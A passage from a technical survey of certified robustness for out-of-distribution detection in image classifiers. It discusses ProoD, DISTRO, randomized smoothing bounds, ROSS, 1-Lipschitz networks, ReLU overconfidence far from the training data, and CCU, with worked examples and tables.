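ProoD's larger loss is in guaranteed AUC, which is lower than the discriminator's alone in every row of the table, by 11 points for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and by 35 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The discriminator alone detects unaltered outliers poorly, with a clean AUC of 62.9% in the CIFAR-10 case. ProoD gets its clean performance from the classifier, but combining the two weakens the discriminator's guarantee.

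*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) lists three practical limits of ProoD: low certified accuracy, dependence on external datasets, and poor scaling because interval bounds work badly for large models. ProoD does depend on external data, as Meinke and colleagues acknowledge. Certified accuracy concerns labels around in-distribution images, which ProoD does not try to protect. The scaling objection applies only to the discriminator, since the classifier needs no interval bounds. Franco and colleagues' method reuses ProoD's mixture and certified discriminator, and adds a denoiser in front of the classifier.

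The claim is hardest to support at a fixed threshold. The table below gives the percentage of outliers that pass when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution images pass. The guaranteed figure is the proven upper bound on that percentage under attack.

| In-distribution data and outliers | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone, clean | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
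| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 48.0 | 99.9 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 9.1 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 84.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 18.5 | 100.0 | 59.2 | 65.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet, cars | 0.0 | 100.0 | 51.7 | 63.7 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images, ProoD's certificate guarantees almost nothing, and the attacks got at least 99.7% of the altered outliers accepted in all four cases. Such a threshold has to lie below the confidence of fairly uncertain genuine images, and nearly every outlier's certified cap on confidence is above that level. The guaranteed AUC can still be 50% or 60% because the pairs that count towards it involve the most confident in-distribution images. An operator who wanted protection from the certificate would have to raise the threshold into that range and reject many genuine inputs.

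Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method, including ProoD, can give non-trivial bounds on this rate. Their own discriminator is a partial exception when used as a separate gate in front of the classifier. It would provably stop about 36% of the altered car pictures while refusing 5% of the animals. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it would provably stop only about one altered outlier in eight.

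## Certificates from random noise and from limits on slope

ProoD applies interval arithmetic only to a small discriminator, which detects outliers poorly by itself. A large network can be certified without calculating bounds layer by layer. If its score can rise only at a limited rate as the input changes, the score at an outlier gives an upper bound on the score at every nearby input. Averaging a score over random noise limits its slope, and so does building the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs.

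### Why averaging limits the slope

Let $s(x)$ be a score between 0 and 1, such as the confidence. Randomized smoothing replaces it with its average over Gaussian noise,

$$\bar{s}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[s(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. A network's own score can jump from 0.1 to 0.9 within a tiny distance. The average can't, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from two clouds that mostly overlap, and only the part that doesn't overlap can change the average. When the two inputs are $\sigma$ apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, the clouds share about 62% of their mass, so the averages differ by at most 0.38.

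Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved a sharper limit that depends on the starting value. If the smoothed score at an outlier $z$ is $p$, then at every point $z'$ within $\ell_2$ distance $e$,

$$\bar{s}(z')\le\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{e}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, give the same bound for scores in any fixed interval.

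The formula comes from the worst score function with average $p$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that, when an attacker moves the input in some direction, this function is 1 beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and 0 in front of it. For $p=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.12$, a fifth of the noisy copies must fall beyond the boundary, which puts it 0.101 ahead of the outlier. A move of 0.06 leaves the boundary 0.041 ahead, and 37% of the copies then fall beyond it. A move of 0.12 takes the input past the boundary, and 56% of the copies then fall beyond it. The smoothed score is therefore at most about 0.37 within a radius of 0.06 and 0.56 within a radius of 0.12.

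Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler limit, that the slope is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma\approx0.80/\sigma$ everywhere. This limit is valid but loose, and in the example it gives 0.60 and 1.00 instead of 0.37 and 0.56. The curved bound is steepest at $p=0.5$, where its slope is only $0.40/\sigma$.

Neither bound depends on the network's depth or architecture, and the number of classes hardly matters. If $p$ is the largest of the averaged class probabilities before perturbation, every other class has probability at most $p$, so one formula bounds them all. GOOD, by contrast, needs a separate bound for every ordered pair of classes. Researchers have also derived smoothing certificates from differential privacy and from Rényi divergence, but *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) reports that the worst-case argument has performed best.

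### Sampling error and cost

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network, so the verifier draws $m$ noisy copies and allows for chance. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the true average that fails with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$p\le\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s(z+\delta_j)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, the margin is 0.019. A measured average of 0.200 is then treated as 0.219, and the two bounds in the example rise to 0.39 and 0.59. The failure probability applies to each input separately, so in a test set of 1,000 outliers about one bound could be false.

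More copies shrink the margin but never remove it, which limits the radius that a verifier can certify however well the network behaves. Certificates for labels have the same limitation. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) compute a lower binomial confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the most common class. This bound is slightly below 1 even when every copy receives the same class. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies.

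The computing time depends mostly on the network that processes the copies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put CIFAR images through a diffusion model and a classifier at 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card. At that rate, 10,000 copies of one image take 12 seconds, and certificates for 1,000 outliers take about three and a half hours. The certificate covers only the smoothed detector, so an operator who wants its protection also has to average over noisy copies of every incoming image, and those averages have their own sampling error.

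Kumar and colleagues tighten the bound by using the distribution of the copies' scores as well as the average. Suppose half of the copies of an outlier score 0.1 and half score 0.3. The average is 0.2, but the sample contradicts the worst case above, in which a fifth of the copies score 1. Their method applies the curved bound to the share of copies above each of several thresholds and adds up the results. At a distance of $\sigma$, with 10,000 copies and the sampling error included, this gives a bound of about 0.37 instead of 0.59. They prove both upper and lower bounds. An outlier detector needs the upper bound, but their experiments test only the lower one, which guarantees that the confidence in the predicted class stays high.

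All of these bounds assume that the network handles noisy images well, but ordinary networks don't. One remedy is to train the network on noisy images. Salman and colleagues also trained on images attacked to fool the smoothed classifier, which raised the share of ImageNet pictures with a certified correct label at an $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Carlini and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and remove the noise from the image before classifying it. They find the step of a diffusion model's noise schedule that has the same proportion of noise to image as the chosen $\sigma$, then run the model once to estimate the clean picture. Running all the remaining steps is slower and makes the classifier less accurate, perhaps because the model starts to add detail that wasn't in the original. On ImageNet, the single step gave certified labels for 71% of pictures at a radius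 of 0.5.

### DISTRO

Franco and colleagues applied this denoiser to outlier detection. Their system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's classifier and discriminator, but adds noise to the image and denoises it once before passing it to the classifier. ProoD's cap on confidence is computed as if the classifier were fully certain, so it remains valid whatever the denoiser does.

The table gives AUCs in percent, averaged over several sets of test outliers, including pure noise. The attack and the guarantee use an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01. For the "retrained" rows, Franco and colleagues retrained the models with a ResNet-18 and a subset of 50,000 training outliers.

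| In-distribution data | Model | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 95.5 | 98.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 95.5 | 98.7 | 83.2 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | ProoD | 95.2 | 96.9 | 64.6 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained | DISTRO | 95.2 | 96.8 | 71.7 | 59.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 76.8 | 90.9 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 76.8 | 90.9 | 62.8 | 37.5 |
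| CIFAR-100, retrained | ProoD | 77.8 | 89.5 | 49.2 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | DISTRO | 77.7 | 88.9 | 51.9 | 29.7 |

The denoiser helps against attacks on labels, which ProoD does not address. At radius 2/255, it raises accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.7% to 73.3%. Its benefit for outliers is less certain. The adversarial AUC rises by 19 points with the original models but by only 3 to 7 with the retrained ones. The guaranteed AUC never improves, and it falls in the retrained models, probably because denoising slightly lowers confidence on in-distribution images, so fewer of them exceed the caps.

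The proof covers none of the gain, so the evidence for it depends on how strong the attacks were. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the random noise makes gradients less reliable and standard attacks much weaker. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion denoising in front of DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network, with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel value. With little noise, accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 95%, but it fell to 46.3% under a standard gradient attack and to 2.2% under an attack that uses randomly shifted, resized and otherwise transformed copies. Neither attack took the denoiser into account, and attacks that did were more effective still. With a lot of noise the attacks failed, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 80.6%. These experiments tested classification rather than outlier detection,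 but they may still bear on DISTRO. Its accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes, as one would expect from a denoiser that works with little noise, the setting in which Belousov and colleagues found the defense weak.

### What DISTRO's $\ell_2$ figure measures

Franco and colleagues also report an $\ell_2$ "guaranteed AUC", which they compute by smoothing and which works for any classifier. Their theorem starts from the largest averaged class probability $p$. If $p>1/2$, they show that the smoothed confidence satisfies

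$$\max_k\,\bar{p}_k(x+\delta)\le p+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\quad\text{whenever}\quad\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The smoothed classifier provably keeps its label within the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Multiplying this radius by the constant slope limit $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ gives the extra term. The inequality is true but unsuitable for comparing outliers with in-distribution images, as a few values for $\sigma=0.12$ show. The last column applies the curved bound at the same radius.

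| $p$ | Radius | Value DISTRO uses | Curved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | none | 0 | – |
| 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.063 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | 1.92 | 0.99 |

Once $p$ exceeds about 0.66, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The radius also varies by input. It is largest where $p$ is highest and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches one half, so the resulting AUC does not correspond to any single attacker's budget. Franco and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum radius, but they count any radius above zero in their reported figures.

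The most serious problem is that inputs with $p$ at or below one half receive a score of 0. The slope limit holds for every $p$, although Franco and colleagues explain the score by saying that the limit fails for these inputs. Only the guarantee about the label is lost. An outlier with $p=0.45$ has a smoothed confidence of 0.45 before any attack, so 0 cannot be an upper bound. Most outliers that the detector handles well fall into this group, and the metric treats them as if no attack could raise their scores.

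In-distribution images go through the same calculation. As the table shows, the value rises with $p$, so it ranks any two inputs above one half exactly as $p$ does and ties all the others at the bottom. The $\ell_2$ "guaranteed AUC" is therefore an AUC for unattacked inputs under noise, with many ties. Suppose two in-distribution images have $p=0.90$ and $p=0.60$, and two outliers have $p=0.45$ and $p=0.30$. DISTRO's metric is 100% however far the attacker may move the outliers. If the attacker may move them by 0.12, the curved bounds for them are 0.81 and 0.68. Only the image at 0.90 scores above these bounds, so the AUC actually guaranteed is 50%. At a distance of 0.24, it is 0%.

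Franco and colleagues may also have counted votes instead of averaging probabilities. They used 10,000 copies and a binomial confidence test, which suits vote counts better. If their $p$ is a share of votes, an outlier whose copies are all classified as "dog" with a confidence of 0.15 would count as maximally certain. Kumar and colleagues, who warn about this difference, found that the certified radius of a label had very little correlation with the classifier's confidence in smoothed networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

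DISTRO's 89.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.4% for ProoD, indicates that in-distribution images keep a clear prediction under noise more often than outliers do. This difference is a good starting point for a certificate, because the curved bound is lowest when $p$ is low. A guaranteed AUC would need one fixed distance $e$, the curved bound for every outlier, and a lower confidence limit on the smoothed score of every in-distribution image. The same 10,000 noisy copies would be enough for this calculation. Until someone does it, the 89.0% does not guarantee any level of detection under an attack of a given size.

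The paper's headline result depends heavily on the choice of metric. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO averages 77.1% over thirteen measures, compared with 64.1% for ProoD. The three measures based on the $\ell_2$ calculation account for more than half of that gain.

The results for ATOM raise further doubts. ATOM has the highest $\ell_2$ figure on CIFAR-10, 97.2%, although its certified accuracy is 0% at the same noise level. According to Franco and colleagues, any slight perturbation of an image activates ATOM's outlier class. If so, CIFAR-10 images should lose their high scores under noise, and it is hard to see how they could outrank the outliers. The paper also lists an $\ell_\infty$ guaranteed AUC of 97.6% for the retrained ATOM network, beside an adversarial AUC of 62.8%. The guaranteed AUC cannot, by definition, exceed the adversarial one, and ATOM has no interval certificate that could produce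 a guarantee. The corresponding entry for the original ATOM network is 0. The paper does not explain the 97.6% figure, which is best disregarded.

### Medians for scores without a limit

The curved bound needs a score with a known minimum and maximum. Many detectors threshold quantities without such a range, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the energy, $\log\sum_k\exp f_k(x)$. For these scores, an average has no useful guarantee because a tiny share of noisy copies could have enormous scores. If one copy in a hundred scores 1,000, it adds 10 to the average. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) faced this problem when certifying the predicted positions of objects in a picture, and replaced the average with the median.

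The guarantee follows from the same curved bound, which applies to the share of noisy copies that score at least $t$, for any threshold $t$, because that share lies between 0 and 1. For the median to reach $t$ after the input moves a distance $e$, at least half of the copies must score at least $t$ there. The bound allows this only if a share of at least $\Phi(-e/\sigma)$ already did so before the move. The median after the move is therefore at most the $\Phi(e/\sigma)$ quantile of the original copies' scores.

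This upper limit is the 69th percentile of the scores of noisy copies of the unaltered outlier for $e=\sigma/2$, the 84th for $e=\sigma$, and the 98th for $e=2\sigma$. If 84% of the noisy copies have an energy below 4, no attack of length $\sigma$ can push the median energy above 4, even if the remaining copies score 1,000. The lower limit is the corresponding low percentile, the 16th for $e=\sigma$, and protects in-distribution inputs against attacks that force false alarms.

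As with averages, the number of copies limits the radius, because a sample contains little information about extreme percentiles. With 25 copies, the highest score is an upper bound, at 99.9% confidence, only for percentiles up to about the 76th, which limits the radius to $0.7\sigma$. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about $3.2\sigma$.

Scores without a limit also arise in Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set. For three classes, a model might output the parameters (2, 1, 1) or (200, 100, 100). Both give average probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, but the larger total expresses much more certainty, and a detector can reject inputs with a small total. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, showed that attacks can target this certainty directly,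 making it high for outliers and low for in-distribution data. They found that models with standard training were not robust, and tried training them on attacked labels, attacked uncertainty estimates and random noise. They also presented the first study of certifiable robustness for these models.

### Smoothing without a certificate

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use the median as a practical defense for networks that are already trained. Their method, ROSS, computes a base score for 25 noisy copies with $\sigma=0.1$. It takes the median $M$ and the median absolute deviation $D$, which is the typical distance of a copy's score from $M$. The final score is

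$$S=\min(t,M)+\max(0,M-t)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{D}\Big),$$

where $t$ is the median score that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed, and $\lambda=0.05$. Inputs below $t$ keep their median score. Inputs above it receive a bonus, which is larger if their score is stable under noise. With $t=0.5$ and $M=0.8$, a deviation of 0.05 gives a score of 1.1 and a deviation of 0.01 gives 2.3.

The table shows AUCs in percent, averaged over six collections of test outliers, after a 40-step attack that raises the outliers' scores. The fDBD score estimates how far an input's features lie from the boundary between classes, and GEN is a generalised entropy of the class probabilities.

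| In-distribution data and base score | Undefended, 2/255 | ROSS, 2/255 | Undefended, 8/255 | ROSS, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, confidence | 57.8 | 77.7 | 3.8 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 55.2 | 80.6 | 3.2 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, GEN | 56.9 | 78.8 | 3.5 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10, fDBD | 69.5 | 81.0 | 17.9 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100, confidence | 43.1 | 61.1 | 5.7 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 47.4 | 64.0 | 5.2 | 43.9 |
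| CIFAR-100, GEN | 47.0 | 64.2 | 5.9 | 43.9 |
| CIFAR-100, fDBD | 51.2 | 65.4 | 11.0 | 44.7 |

ROSS improves every score substantially, and gives similar results when the attack lowers the scores of in-distribution images instead. An ordinary confidence score takes 9.6 milliseconds per image, and processing 25 copies in parallel adds less than 2 milliseconds. At 8/255, though, the best result on CIFAR-10 is only 58.8%, and all four scores remain below chance on CIFAR-100.

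Most of the protection probably comes from the median. Stoica and colleagues argue that outliers have less stable scores than in-distribution images, and with GEN as the base score, stability alone separates the two on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 70.5%. But the AUC is 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, so outliers tend to have the more stable scores on those datasets. The bonus then makes almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, the clean AUC is 69.8% with the bonus and 69.9% with the median alone.

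Noise also reduces detection when nobody attacks. For GEN on CIFAR-10, Stoica and colleagues report these AUCs for different noise levels:

| $\sigma$ | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 50.5 |

At the highest noise level, the attack changes little because the detector already performs poorly without it. Compared with the lowest noise level, the chosen setting's AUC is 6 points lower on clean inputs but 35 points higher under the strong attack.

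A weak attack could make ROSS look more robust than it is. The main experiments use an attack that follows the gradient of the base score at the image itself and ignores the smoothing. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker the most precise direction. They also tried an adaptive attack, which targets ROSS directly and averages gradients over noise. At radius 4/255 it was weaker, leaving the AUC about 3 points higher than the main attack did. Attacks without gradients could not reliably degrade the score within 8/255.

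The failure of the adaptive attack is weaker evidence than it looks. If the optimization works, an attack on the real score should do at least as well as an attack on a substitute, so the worse result suggests that the optimization worked poorly. The experiment used only five noisy copies. When Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers, their method was also less effective than attacking the unsmoothed network when it used a single noise sample. With more samples it became the more effective attack, and it kept improving up to about 128 samples. An adaptive attack on ROSS with that many samples would be a much better test.

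ROSS could also have a guarantee, although Stoica and colleagues give no certified AUC. The final score exceeds $t$ exactly when the median does, so the percentile bound on the median applies to the decision at that threshold. With 25 copies and $\sigma=0.1$, the guarantee could cover an $\ell_2$ radius of up to 0.07. A change of 2/255 in every pixel value of a CIFAR image has an $\ell_2$ length of 0.43, so none of the attacks in the table would fall within the guarantee. At other thresholds, the guarantee would also need a bound on $D$, because an attacker can raise the final score by making it more stable.

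### Networks with a built-in slope limit

Smoothing imposes a limit on the slope after training. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build it into the network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance between its inputs. A network has this property if none of its layers stretches distances, since the limits multiply from layer to layer. For such a score $s$ and any outlier $z$,

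$$\max_{\|z'-z\|_2\le e}s(z')\le s(z)+e.$$

Computing the certificate takes a single addition and no noisy copies. The certificate has no probability of failure and applies to the network the operator actually uses. The guaranteed AUC for any radius $e$ is found by adding $e$ to every outlier's score and counting pairs as usual. Suppose two in-distribution inputs score 0.4 and 0.1 and two outliers score −0.2 and −0.5, so the clean AUC is 100%. At a radius of 0.25, the outliers count as 0.05 and −0.25, and the AUC is still 100%. At 0.5, they count as 0.3 and 0, and the AUC falls to 75%. Béthune and colleagues call this measure certified AUROC and point out that it takes no more computation than an ordinary AUC. Unlike DISTRO's $\ell_2$ figure, it refers to the same attack for every outlier.

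A low slope alone does not give a good certificate, because dividing any score by 1,000 makes it flatter but also shrinks the gaps between in-distribution inputs and outliers by the same factor. Béthune and colleagues therefore train the network to approximate the signed distance to the boundary of the region that contains the in-distribution data, positive inside and negative outside. This function rises as fast as the slope limit allows along the shortest path from an outlier to that region, so it separates the outlier from the data as much as any 1-Lipschitz score can. The method is for one-class classification, which means it recognises a single kind of data and does not sort that data into classes.

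Béthune and colleagues report that the method is competitive with others on tabular and image data and much more robust to attacks. Its guarantee works best where distance in the input space reflects what makes something an outlier. This is often plausible for tables of measurements but less so for photographs, since a CIFAR-100 image of a chimpanzee may be closer in pixel values to some CIFAR-10 animal images than two pictures of dogs are to each other. A 1-Lipschitz score can't differ between two images by more than the distance between them, so it can't separate the chimpanzee from those animals by more than a small amount.

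## Guarantees for inputs far from all training data

The certificate of a 1-Lipschitz network weakens steadily with distance, and every other certificate so far also covers only a ball around a known outlier. A different kind of guarantee involves no particular outlier. It describes the confidence as an input moves away from all training data without limit. With $x$ as a direction and $\alpha$ as the distance along it, the two kinds of guarantee are

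$$\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}\text{confidence}(z')\le c\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\text{confidence}(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{K}.$$

Neither the ball bound nor the limit implies the other. The ball bound holds at every point of one small region but gives no information outside it. The limit only describes confidence as distance along a ray goes to infinity, so confidence can still be 99% at any given finite distance.

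### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which also introduced ACET, proved that the confidence of an ordinary ReLU network tends to 1 along almost every ray, when it should become low far from the data. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLUs, and average and max pooling.

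In the proof, each combination of active and inactive units defines a convex region of the input space with flat sides, where the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$. A ray that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. There, logit $k$ equals $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The logit with the steepest slope eventually exceeds all the others by an amount that grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

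Suppose that in the final region two logits are $f_1=0.3\alpha-1$ and $f_2=0.2\alpha+2$.

| $\alpha$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 8 | 8 | tie | 0.50 |
| 60 | 17 | 14 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 29 | 22 | 1 | 0.999 |

The confidence first falls and then rises towards 1 for a different class from the one initially predicted. Dividing the logits by 10, as some detectors do to soften the probabilities, only delays this, so the confidence reaches 0.999 at $\alpha=730$ instead of $\alpha=100$.

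If both slopes were 0.2, the lead would stay at 3 and the confidence at 0.95. The theorem therefore requires that no region has two identical rows in $V$. Two different rows can still give the same slope along a ray, but only for a negligible set of directions, so the theorem holds for "almost every" direction. Hein and colleagues found it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would violate the condition unless its output were constant.

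The fault comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$, one for each training point $x_l$. Far from every training point, all the terms approach zero, so the logits approach equality and the confidence approaches $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes.

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and the proof does not automatically carry over to them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network whose outputs diverged on both sides, so smoothness alone evidently does not keep outputs bounded. A single GELU behaves differently, growing linearly for large positive inputs but going to zero for large negative ones.

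To measure how far from the training data networks become overconfident, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. For ordinary networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. ACET raised it to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and to about $3\times10^{15}$ on MNIST, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Training on perturbed outliers, as ACET does, can move the overconfidence further from the training data but cannot remove it.

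### Averaging over networks

Averaging the predictions of many networks helps only partly. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that several common uncertainty scores for groups of ReLU networks converge to fixed values as a feature becomes extreme. For example, if three of five networks become certain of one class and two of another, the average confidence stays at 60% however much further the input moves.

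Bayesian networks have a similar limit. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves for two classes that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps confidence far from the training data below 1, at a level that depends on the distribution's covariance. For example, suppose that when the input is scaled by $\alpha$, class 1's lead over class 2 has mean $0.1\alpha$ and standard deviation $0.1\alpha$. At large $\alpha$, nearly every draw of the weights predicts one class with near certainty, and 84% of the draws favour class 1. The averaged confidence therefore tends to 84%, far above the 50% of complete uncertainty.

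Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining overconfidence to the output variance, which grows only with the square of the distance from the training data. They add infinitely many ReLU features in the form of a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. This makes the standard deviation outgrow the mean, so the sampled outputs split evenly between the two classes and the confidence falls to 50%. The extension can be added to trained networks with little extra computation.

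### Gaussian densities around the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, instead attached two density models to an ordinary classifier. Their method, CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), was the first to give a neural network both a limit guarantee and certified balls around outliers. One mixture of 100 Gaussians, $p_{\text{in}}$, models the in-distribution data, and another, $p_{\text{out}}$, models the training outliers. CCU mixes the classifier's probabilities with uniform ones by the formula that ProoD later adopted, but the weight $q$ on the classifier comes from the two densities instead of a discriminator. When both kinds of input are equally common, as the experiments assume, it is

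$$q(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

This weight goes to zero far away because a narrow Gaussian falls off faster than a wide one. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the data lie on a line, with one Gaussian for the in-distribution data and one for the outliers. Both are centred at 0, with standard deviations 1 and 2 respectively. At distance $d$ from the centre, the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ is $2e^{-3d^2/8}$. Even if the classifier is completely certain, the confidence cannot exceed 70% at the centre, 38% at distance 2 and 10.4% at distance 4.

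The general theorem requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every in-distribution one. Training can break this condition, so Meinke and Hein reset the outlier widths after each update to at least twice the largest in-distribution width. They preferred Gaussians to more powerful density models, such as variational autoencoders, because nobody can control how those models behave far from the data. The theorem also gives an explicit distance beyond which the confidence is within a chosen margin of $1/K$. In the example, the confidence stays below 11% at distances beyond about 3.7.

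For a ball of radius $R$ around an outlier, CCU computes an upper bound on $p_{\text{in}}$ by treating the outlier as if it were $R$ closer to every in-distribution centre. It computes a lower bound on $p_{\text{out}}$ by treating the outlier as if it were $R$ further from every outlier centre. In the example, at distance 5 with $R=1$, this gives an upper bound of 15%. The true maximum is lower, at 10.4%, because no point can be at distances 4 and 6 from the same centre.

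Meinke and Hein tested these certificates on 200 images of uniform noise for each dataset. Around each image they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the uniform value, or 11% for ten classes. They attacked every method inside those balls, with 500 steps and 50 random starts. On CIFAR-10 the adversarial AUC was 0.0% for ordinary training and outlier exposure, 99.9% for ACET and 100% for CCU. CCU's accuracy and its detection of unaltered outliers stayed close to those of outlier exposure.

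CCU's guaranteed AUC was 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on CIFAR-100. It falls short of 100% because CCU gives some genuine test images (5.3% on CIFAR-10) a confidence below the certified cap. The CIFAR-100 guarantee exceeds what any other method achieved under attack. Meinke and Hein claim the same for CIFAR-10, but their own figure for ACET is higher there. The comparison also favours CCU because the balls are constructed so that CCU can certify them, and uniform noise is about the easiest outlier to detect.

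### Why the bounds failed under the $\ell_\infty$ norm

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CCU on CIFAR-10 against changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, and its guaranteed AUC was 0 for every collection of outliers, including uniform noise. It was also 0 on MNIST and SVHN, where they allowed larger changes.

Part of the failure comes from converting one kind of ball into another. CCU measures distance as $\|C^{-1/2}(x-y)\|_2$, where $C$ is a covariance matrix of the in-distribution images. A change therefore counts heavily in directions along which those images hardly vary, and CCU's balls are long, thin ellipsoids in pixel space. To certify an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$, which is a cube, one needs an ellipsoid large enough to contain it:

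$$R=r\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $d$ is now the number of pixel values and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest eigenvalue of $C$. (Bitterwolf and colleagues print the largest eigenvalue of $C$ in this place, but the metric calls for the largest eigenvalue of its inverse.)

Both factors enlarge the region that CCU has to certify to cover the cube. For CIFAR, $\sqrt d\approx55$, so the corners of the cube are 0.55 from its centre. Meinke and Hein allow the smallest eigenvalue to be a millionth of the largest, which makes the ellipsoid 1,000 times longer in one direction than in another. If it extends 0.55 in its shortest direction, it extends about 550 in its longest, ten times the diagonal of the box that contains all possible images. The caps CCU obtained for these regions exceeded the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image.

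On uniform noise, CCU lacks a guarantee only because of this mismatch between norms. Its adversarial AUC was 100%, and Bitterwolf and colleagues also attribute the missing guarantee to the incompatible norms. On real images, the detector itself fails. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the attacks cut its AUC to 23.3% for CIFAR-100 and 14.8% for SVHN, and they cut the AUC of a digit classifier to 3.1% for letters. No proof could certify a higher AUC than these. Meinke and colleagues explain that Gaussian mixtures are too weak to model complex images, so CCU gives no guarantee for outliers close to the data. When the mixtures mistake such an outlier for in-distribution data, $q$ is near 1 and CCU relies only on the unprotected classifier.

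### ProoD's limit theorem

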